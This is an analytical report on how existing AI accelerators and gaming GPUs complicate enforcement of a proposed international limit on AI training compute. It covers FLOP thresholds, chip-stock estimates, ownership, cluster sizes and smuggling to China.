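# The Existing Stock of AI Accelerators and Gaming GPUs as an Enforcement Problem

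## What a limit on AI training would have to control

A limit on AI training is a rule that bans training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, or requires such training to be monitored. Several groups have proposed such a limit as the core of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Training at that scale takes large numbers of specialized chips, so most of the proposals would enforce the limit by having inspectors track the chips and check what their owners do with them. This looks feasible for chips that have not been made yet, because only a handful of companies can make them. But companies, universities, governments and private individuals already own millions of capable chips, and an agreement would have to deal with those too.

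*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is an article-by-article draft of one such agreement. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft is a useful test case because it gives numbers for most of what an agreement would have to specify, although other proposals set looser limits.

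### Training runs and the chips they need

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During a training run, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The run that starts from scratch, usually on a huge body of text, is pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training, which adapts the model to tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Running the finished model for users (inference) does not change the parameters.

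Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and depends partly on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The Nvidia H100, the data-center chip that most writers on this subject use for comparison, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit. An "H100-equivalent" is computing speed equal to that of one H100, and the MIRI draft defines it at 16-bit precision.

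Even at these speeds, a single chip is too slow to train a large model. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the well-known open models of 2025 took, would occupy one H100 for more than 30 years. Developers therefore split the work among hundreds or thousands of chips.

Developers also need many chips to train a large model because of memory limits. A chip works on numbers held in its accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to it, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100 regardless of the chip's speed. Training usually requires storing several more values for every parameter.

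Chips that share a model have to exchange results at every step, so the interconnect, the links that carry data between them, can slow the whole run. If each machine has to send 200 gigabytes of updates, a 25-gigabit-per-second link takes about a minute, while a one-gigabit home connection takes almost half an hour, during which the chips are mostly idle. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms takes far more bandwidth than inference, so slow cables would in effect limit a set of chips to running existing models. Low-communication training, in which several sites train one model and exchange updates only occasionally, makes slow links less of an obstacle, so the MIRI draft would restrict research on it.

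An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for training and running AI models in data centers, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. A gaming GPU is a graphics chip sold to consumers. Drawing a game scene, like training an AI model, requires many simple multiplications at once, so a gaming GPU can also do the arithmetic of AI training, but it is slower and has less memory and slower links to other chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Inspectors could recognize today's accelerators by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, but Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft applies to groups of chips based on their total speed and memory, however the chips are marketed, so it would cover a large enough collection of gaming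 GPUs.

### How long a run takes

Four quantities determine the length of a training run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Peak speed is the chip's maximum at a given precision. Utilization is the share of that maximum the run achieves, with the rest lost while chips wait for memory or for other chips. The formula therefore counts slow links between chips as low utilization. It has no term for memory capacity, so it overstates what a group of chips can do with a model that barely fits in their memory.

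In their notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues apply this to 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. They assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, which they consider realistic but somewhat optimistic. Half of the 8-bit peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s for all 16. At that rate the chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. At 16-bit precision and the same utilization, both times double. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer who switches to 8 bits finishes sooner but gains no extra allowance.

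Solving the same formula for the number of chips shows how much depends on where negotiators set the limit. Under these assumptions, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which name a limit in FLOP. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold for a ban among the four. One other proposal bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, and two ban them above 10^27. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

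| Total FLOP | What the figure marks | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts in the MIRI draft | 7.3 days | 1 (in about four months) |
| 10^24 | Ban in the MIRI draft | 2 years | 32 |
| 10^25 | Ban in one other proposal | 20 years | 320 |
| 10^26 | Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 200 years | 3,200 |
| 10^27 | Ban in two other proposals | 2,000 years | 32,000 |

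The times in the table assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization for every group of chips, which is optimistic for the largest runs on the smallest groups, where memory would be a constraint. Under a ban at 10^27, enforcers would be looking for sites with tens of thousands of accelerators, but under the MIRI draft, four servers with eight H100s each would be enough to break the ban within a year.

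### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft does not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Models from before the agreement would stay legal, including much larger ones, but developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

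MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a practical reason to limit training computation rather than model abilities, which are the actual concern. Developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, but they can estimate the FLOP beforehand, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. MIRI grants that computation tracks ability only roughly. Better data and algorithms make a model more capable for the same FLOP.

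The limits are low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and because MIRI expected one to two years of algorithmic progress before any agreement could start. MIRI therefore chose to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than was used for models that were already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says "could mean decades."

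No such agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and diplomacy since then has fallen well short of one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training.

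In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before post-training, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss figures. These limits would be voluntary and apply to models, and they would not restrict chips held by anyone who had not agreed to them.

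### Why chips already sold are a separate problem

New accelerators depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of their advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but still judge that monitoring production is quite feasible. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production, since there are so few plants to close.

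Nothing comparable exists for a chip that has already been sold. Inspectors would have to establish who owns it, where it is and what it is connected to, and do so again if it is resold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, published research has traced roughly three quarters of the world's AI accelerators, which number about 20 million, to the companies that own them. Knowing the owner does not always reveal which building the chips are in. Each year without an agreement adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to trace this way.

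Scher and colleagues argue that the old stock will still matter even if new chips soon dwarf it, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. The formula supports this, since it includes the chips used for the run but not those owned by the rest of the world. A thousand hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days whether they made up a thousandth of global computing power or a millionth. The old stock matters less to a government whose main fear is falling behind a rival, since a small hidden cluster would not close that gap.

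Scher and colleagues doubt that asking owners to register their chips would give enough assurance, because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. They also don't think technical controls can replace the search for chips. An owner whose location is unknown could decline to install a firmware update, so a retrofit (a control added to a chip after its sale) works reliably only once inspectors know where the chip is.

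### Three tasks for enforcement

In a July 2026 analysis for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks. The first is to control new supply by tracking every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility. The second is to find the chips that buyers already have, then monitor or dismantle them. The third is to prevent misuse of monitored capacity, so that nobody carries out a banned training run inside a declared data center.

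If governments control new supply completely, they have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can add to the hidden stock afterwards. Most owners would presumably declare their chips at that point, and the search would concentrate on the rest. If any new chips escape control, governments have to keep searching indefinitely.

Chips already sold are mainly a problem for the second task, but they also complicate the third. Many older chips lack built-in security features that would let inspectors verify remotely how they are used. Measuring power draw and network traffic might make up for this, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such measurements would work in every case. As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut to a facility they know about.

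Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the limit falls, finding existing capacity will be the first task to fail. They think data centers that nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is some 300 times the 32 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's ban in a year. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on preventing misuse at monitored sites than on the other two tasks.

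Some unmonitored chips would be legal. The MIRI draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, partly to spare hobbyists and partly because smaller groups would be even harder to find. "Undeclared chips" therefore includes legally exempt chips as well as hidden ones, and the training formula applies equally to both. Koopmanschap and Barten count only AI accelerators, not gaming GPUs, although they expect better hardware and low-communication training to make more of the work feasible on consumer chips.

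## How many AI accelerators exist and who holds them

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI accelerators they sell, so outsiders have to estimate the total. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware and models. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The range depends on how long buyers take to install delivered chips. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, the figure is 12 million. Inspectors who visited only working data centers would have missed the other 4 to 8 million, which were in transit, in storage or waiting for a building with enough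 power.

Sales have grown since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs to Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The same page estimates that the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### Physical chips and H100-equivalents

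Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision and the MIRI draft at 16-bit, but the choice rarely changes how a chip rates against an H100. It matters more whether a total measures computing power, in H100-equivalents, or the number of physical chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 20 million accelerators matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips happens to be similar because the many chips slower than an H100 roughly offset the faster ones.

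The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with later corrections for Amazon's chips. The figures for Nvidia, Google and AMD stop in September or October 2025, so the sum is lower than the full-year total.

| Chips | Years of sale counted | Physical chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2022–2023 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million |
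| Google TPU v4 and v4i | 2022–2023 | 0.3 million | 0.04 million |
| Google TPU v5e and v5p | 2022–2025 | 3.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 2022–2025 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–2025 | 1.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 2024 | 0.2–1.0 million | 0.04–0.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024–2025 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
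| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2024–2025 | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |
| AMD Instinct | 2024–2025 | 0.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Google TPU v6e and v7 | 2024–2025 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2024–2025 | 2.5 million | 6.4 million |

The table totals roughly 19 million chips, equivalent to about 17 million H100s. Blackwell chips make up about an eighth of the chips but more than a third of the computing speed, while the A100s and the oldest TPUs in the table make up about 7% of the chips and 2% of the speed. The mismatch is greatest for the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, nearly all in China, but together they equal only about 220,000 H100s.

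Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers, so they leave out the earliest TPUs, the first A100s and the V100, Nvidia's flagship before the A100, which has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. The missing A100s are probably a small part of the stock. Even if Nvidia had sold as many A100s in each of the six quarters before 2022 as it did in the second quarter of 2022, they would add about 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the 2025 total. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired.

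### How the estimates are made

Epoch AI uses the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI chips and servers to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its average price. Nvidia reported $111 billion of this revenue for the nine months to October 2025. The prices come from press reports and analysts, and Epoch AI put the average price of an H100 or H200 at $22,000 to $30,000 that year.

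Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. For sales outside China through October 2025, Huang's figures amount to 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells, while the model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. An inspector who compared that slide with a list of chips would wrongly conclude that half the Blackwells were missing.

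Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys from Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates it from Broadcom's AI revenue and the price per chip. It estimates that about $12 billion of that revenue came from Google in 2025. It calculates the price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory and packaging, which gives about $12,000 for a TPU v7 that costs around $5,000 to make. The least certain step is deciding when production moved from one model to the next. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about models and margins in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined speed rose by 36%.

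The estimate for Amazon changed even more. Epoch AI had estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, largely from the size of the data centers that house them. It cut this to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed the number. The estimate for AMD is based mainly on the company's statement that it sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024. Huawei's numbers come from analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, although the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

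Most of the 90% ranges for individual chips span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the computing speed, and least confident about Amazon. It thinks the makers it does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups, add less than 10%.

### How fast the stock is growing

In its January 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the total computing speed of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and sales grew roughly sixfold. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 update, sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so quarterly sales double about every nine months.

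The total computing speed of all AI chips sold tripled during 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of that year. At that growth rate, most of the stock is always less than a year old. Going by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. That is about two thirds of the computing speed they had sold in all the years before 2025.

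Each year of delay before an agreement therefore doubles or triples the computing speed in buyers' hands. It also increases the share of the stock that inspectors have to account for. To leave no more than 200,000 H100-equivalents outside control, they would have had to account for 99% of the stock at the end of 2025. With a stock of 50 million, they would have to account for 99.6%.

The number of chips is growing more slowly than their combined speed, because each generation is faster. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the number of chips rose about 70%, from about 11 million at the end of 2024 to about 19 million ten months later, while their combined speed grew by about 150%. Faster chips make a search easier in one way, since there are fewer to count for a given amount of computing power, but they also make a powerful cluster more compact. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is as fast as about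 180 H100s.

This growth may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts it can keep rising at the same pace unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Even if spending stopped rising, chipmakers would still add tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned about 550,000, and CoreWeave, the largest specialist in renting out AI chips, owned about 850,000. These seven companies together held about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold.

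These figures are less certain than the sales totals. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. CoreWeave's figures are more certain because it has told US regulators how many chips it operates and how much power its data centers can supply. Mistakenly crediting some of Microsoft's chips to Google would matter little for enforcement, because inspectors would have to visit both companies anyway.

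The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents would take more work. Chinese companies hold about 1.2 million that they bought legally or that Chinese firms made, plus an uncertain number of smuggled ones. Subtracting both groups, using Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, leaves about 2.6 million. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of these. Tesla had about 120,000 in September 2025. Others are in national laboratories or government-supported projects in countries such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI knows of no full list of these owners.

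Companies often use accelerators they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five developers it covers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million (90% range: 1.3 to 2.2 million). The five accounted for 40% to 50% of the capacity then running. Much of the rest served smaller AI companies or ran other software, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. If inspectors visited only the leading AI developers, they would miss about half of the running stock.

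Inspectors need permission from the host country, so it also matters where the chips are. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two governments alone would leave out nearly a fifth of the stock, or more than 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

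### How large the clusters are

Chips are easier to find when many are in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) compiled public data on more than 500 large AI systems from 2019 to 2025. The biggest had over 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

Epoch AI finds that the computing speed of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic rents the chips, had around 500,000, and xAI's two sites in Memphis had about 550,000 between them. Together, these three sites held roughly 5% of the computing speed of all AI chips ever sold.

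Much less is known about small clusters. Pilz and colleagues relied on public information, and the owner of a few dozen servers has little reason to announce them. Neither their dataset nor Epoch AI's ownership data shows how many clusters of 20 or 200 chips exist, although the MIRI draft would require owners to declare anything above 16 H100-equivalents. If the 2.6 million H100-equivalents without a listed owner were all in clusters of 1,000, inspectors would have to find 2,600 clusters, or 26,000 if each cluster held only 100.

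### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded by sending chips there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

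Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Two cases account for about 90% of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI lowers the count to account for this, then scales it up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

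The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two methods and gives more weight to the first.

The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 80%, investigators have already found most of the smuggled chips, while at 10%, smuggling has supplied more of China's AI computing capacity than legal purchases and domestic production combined.

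Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower than Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. They drew partly on 132 listings for banned chips they found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Later work by the newsletter ChinaTalk, including *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, put the total through 2025 at 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's corresponding figure is 466,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its second route.

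Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China's trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may also appear in the indictments.

The smugglers hid these chips from American officials, but reselling them inside China is legal, so the Chinese government may know where many of them are. China could therefore declare them under an agreement, but the United States would have trouble checking the declaration. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the declaration could be complete or could omit more than a million, and either would fit Epoch AI's range.

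### What 1% or 5% of the stock amounts to

If an agreement had started at the end of 2025 and inspectors had accounted for all but 1% or 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 or 1 million H100-equivalents, respectively, would have remained unaccounted for.

| | 1% missing | 5% missing |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents (8-bit), end of 2025 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Number of chips, if all were Blackwells | 79,000 | 400,000 |
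| Number of chips, if all were A100s | 630,000 | 3.2 million (about three times the A100s and A800s counted) |
| H100-equivalents, if the stock reaches 50 million | 500,000 | 2.5 million |

The missing 1% would equal the computing power of the largest data center in the world as of February 2025. If it consisted entirely of Blackwells, it would fill about 1,100 racks. It would have more than 6,000 times the computing power of 32 H100s, which could be enough to break the MIRI draft's ban within a year. However, how much training an owner could do with undeclared chips depends on how many of them the owner can connect.

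Inspectors who relied on public estimates could easily fail to notice that 1% of the stock was missing. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership data had counted about 1 million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, an error of 5% in the world total. The correction for Amazon's Trainium2 chips removed about 700,000 more from Epoch's sales estimates. To detect a gap of 1%, inspectors would need the manufacturers' own shipping records.

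## How many gaming GPUs exist and how useful they are for training

Nobody has published a census of gaming GPUs and no government registers them, so an estimate has to combine three partial sources: shipment figures from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia's occasional statements about its customers, and a monthly survey by Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online store for PC games.

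### Counting the cards

A desktop gaming GPU comes on a graphics card, a board that also carries the chip's memory and cooler. *Q3'26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts shipments at 44.8 million cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts shipments of PC graphics chips of all kinds at 72.8 million in the same quarter, but most of those are on the same piece of silicon as the PC's main processor and are too slow to matter for training. These counts are rough, since the two reports came out a week apart and one has desktop card shipments falling by 9.9% in the quarter and the other by 4%.

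Shipment figures do not show how many cards still work. Jon Peddie Research sells its estimate of that number in a $3,000 report. Only its forecasts are free, and they change considerably. In December 2025, Peddie forecast 152 million desktop cards in use by 2029 in *Global add-in board market* (2025). About half a year later, Peddie forecast 193 million by 2030 in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*.

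Valve's survey shows which chips people own, but only as percentages of the Steam users who agree to take part. The estimate here counts Nvidia's RTX chips, on sale since 2018, because they have matrix-multiplication circuits that make AI training several times faster. In the January 2026 results from Steam (2026), the RTX models listed by name account for 56% of PCs (44% with desktop cards and 12% with laptop chips). Nvidia's older GTX chips, which lack these circuits, account for another 12%.

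Converting these percentages into chip counts requires the number of Steam users. Valve last published an official figure in 2021, an average of 132 million a month. Carless, in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, estimates 198 million for the second half of 2025. He divided Steam's 31.1 million EU users, a figure European law requires Valve to disclose, by the EU's 15.7% share of Steam's data traffic. If each user has one PC, 56% of 198 million gives a central estimate of 111 million RTX chips.

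The low value of 58 million uses Valve's 2021 user count and leaves out laptops. The high value of 200 million starts from Nvidia's statement in January 2024 that more than 100 million of its RTX chips were in use. Based on Jon Peddie Research's quarterly figures, manufacturers shipped roughly 114 million desktop cards of all brands between then and September 2026, assuming that shipments in the last quarter of 2024 matched those in the previous quarter. Nvidia had 88% of this market in mid-2024, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp. If its share was 90% for the whole period, it added about 100 million cards. The high value also assumes that nobody has thrown a card away since 2024, but it leaves out newer laptops, which partly offsets this error.

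The true number is probably above the central value. In January 2026, desktop cards from Nvidia's two newest generations were in about 24% of surveyed PCs, or 47 million machines, but Nvidia sold around 70 million desktop cards in 2024 and 2025. Some of those were older models, but many must be in PCs without Steam, in offices, or in servers.

The survey is also noisy. Khan's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* reports that the RTX 5070's share of PCs rose from under 3% to 9.42% in February 2026 alone. By November it was back at 3.68%. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* links the spike to a surge in responses from users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese. The estimate therefore uses January data, from before the spike.

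### Gaming GPUs beside the H100

Nvidia lists several speeds for each chip, and the most prominent is the least useful for judging training speed. It advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes half of them are zero and can be skipped. Training at 16-bit precision normally uses every number and keeps running totals at 32 bits to limit rounding errors. On that basis, the RTX 5090 reaches 210 trillion FLOP/s, a sixteenth of the advertised figure, and the H100 reaches 989 trillion.

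The RTX 5070 and RTX 3060 were the two most common graphics chips in Valve's November 2026 survey. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the fastest gaming cards of the last two generations.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Fraction of an H100 | Memory | Memory speed | Maximum power | Chips needed to match 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 26 | 1/39 | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | 170 W | 620 |
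| RTX 5070 | 62 | 1/16 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 250 W | 256 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1/6 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 450 W | 96 |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 1/5 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | 76 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | 16 |

The last column shows how many cards it takes to reach the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered cluster, a set of chips large enough that its owner must declare it. MIRI's ratio of 3 to 10 consumer chips per H100 holds for the two fastest cards, but it would take 16 of the most common card to match one H100.

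RTX cards in the January survey average 46 trillion FLOP/s, weighted by each model's share, or 51 trillion for desktop cards alone. Multiplying the average by the number of chips and dividing by the speed of an H100 gives the total in H100 equivalents.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX chips | 58 million | 111 million | 200 million |
| Chips counted | Desktop cards, at Valve's 2021 user count | Desktop cards and laptops, at Carless's user count | Nvidia's 2024 total plus later desktop sales |
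| Average 16-bit speed | 51 trillion FLOP/s | 46 trillion FLOP/s | 46 trillion FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents (16-bit) | 3.0 million | 5.1 million | 9.3 million |

On paper, then, the central estimate for gaming GPUs is about a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI accelerators that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's accelerator figure is based on 8-bit speed. Measured the same way, the gaming total would be about 15% lower, because RTX chips from before 2022 have no 8-bit floating-point mode.

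AMD's chips would add to the total. Its most common gaming card, the Radeon RX 9070 XT, was in 1.68% of surveyed PCs in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp. AMD rates it at 195 trillion FLOP/s, so if the survey is right, this model alone adds around 650,000 H100-equivalents. AMD's older cards add little despite their number, because AMD only began adding matrix circuits to gaming cards in late 2022. KitGuru's *AMD has shipped over 500 million GPUs since 2013* cites a count of 553 million chips, 36% of which (about 200 million) are separate from the main processor.

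Gaming GPUs are becoming a smaller part of the world's training capacity. If every card sold in 2025 had been as fast as an RTX 5070, the year's sales would have come to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The five largest makers of accelerators shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year alone. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, expects card shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, partly because AI data centers are taking a growing share of the world's memory production, which raises the price of graphics cards.

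### Why the paper figure is too high

Most of these cards have too little memory to train large models. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for more precise copies and running averages. A card with 12 gigabytes, such as the RTX 5070, can therefore hold these values for a model of at most 750 million parameters, without leaving any space for intermediate results. An RTX 4090 can hold them for 1.5 billion parameters and an H100 for 5 billion. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 20 H100s, 67 RTX 4090s or 134 RTX 5070s to store these values alone.

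In November 2026, 35% of surveyed PCs had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and 2.32% had 24, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). TechPowerUp suspects that a reporting bug caused recent swings in the memory data, so these figures may be off. Counting cards by model name avoids this problem. The three Nvidia cards with at least 24 gigabytes in the January survey (the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090) were in 1.5% of PCs. That is about 3 million cards, or 460,000 H100-equivalents, 9% of the central estimate.

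Slow links limit how well several gaming cards can share a larger model. H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia dropped direct links from its gaming cards after the RTX 3090, so RTX 4090s communicate through the PC's general-purpose slots at up to 64 gigabytes per second. Cards in different homes have to use internet connections that are hundreds of times slower still. How much of the gaming GPU stock is useful for training depends on how far low-communication training methods can make up for that.

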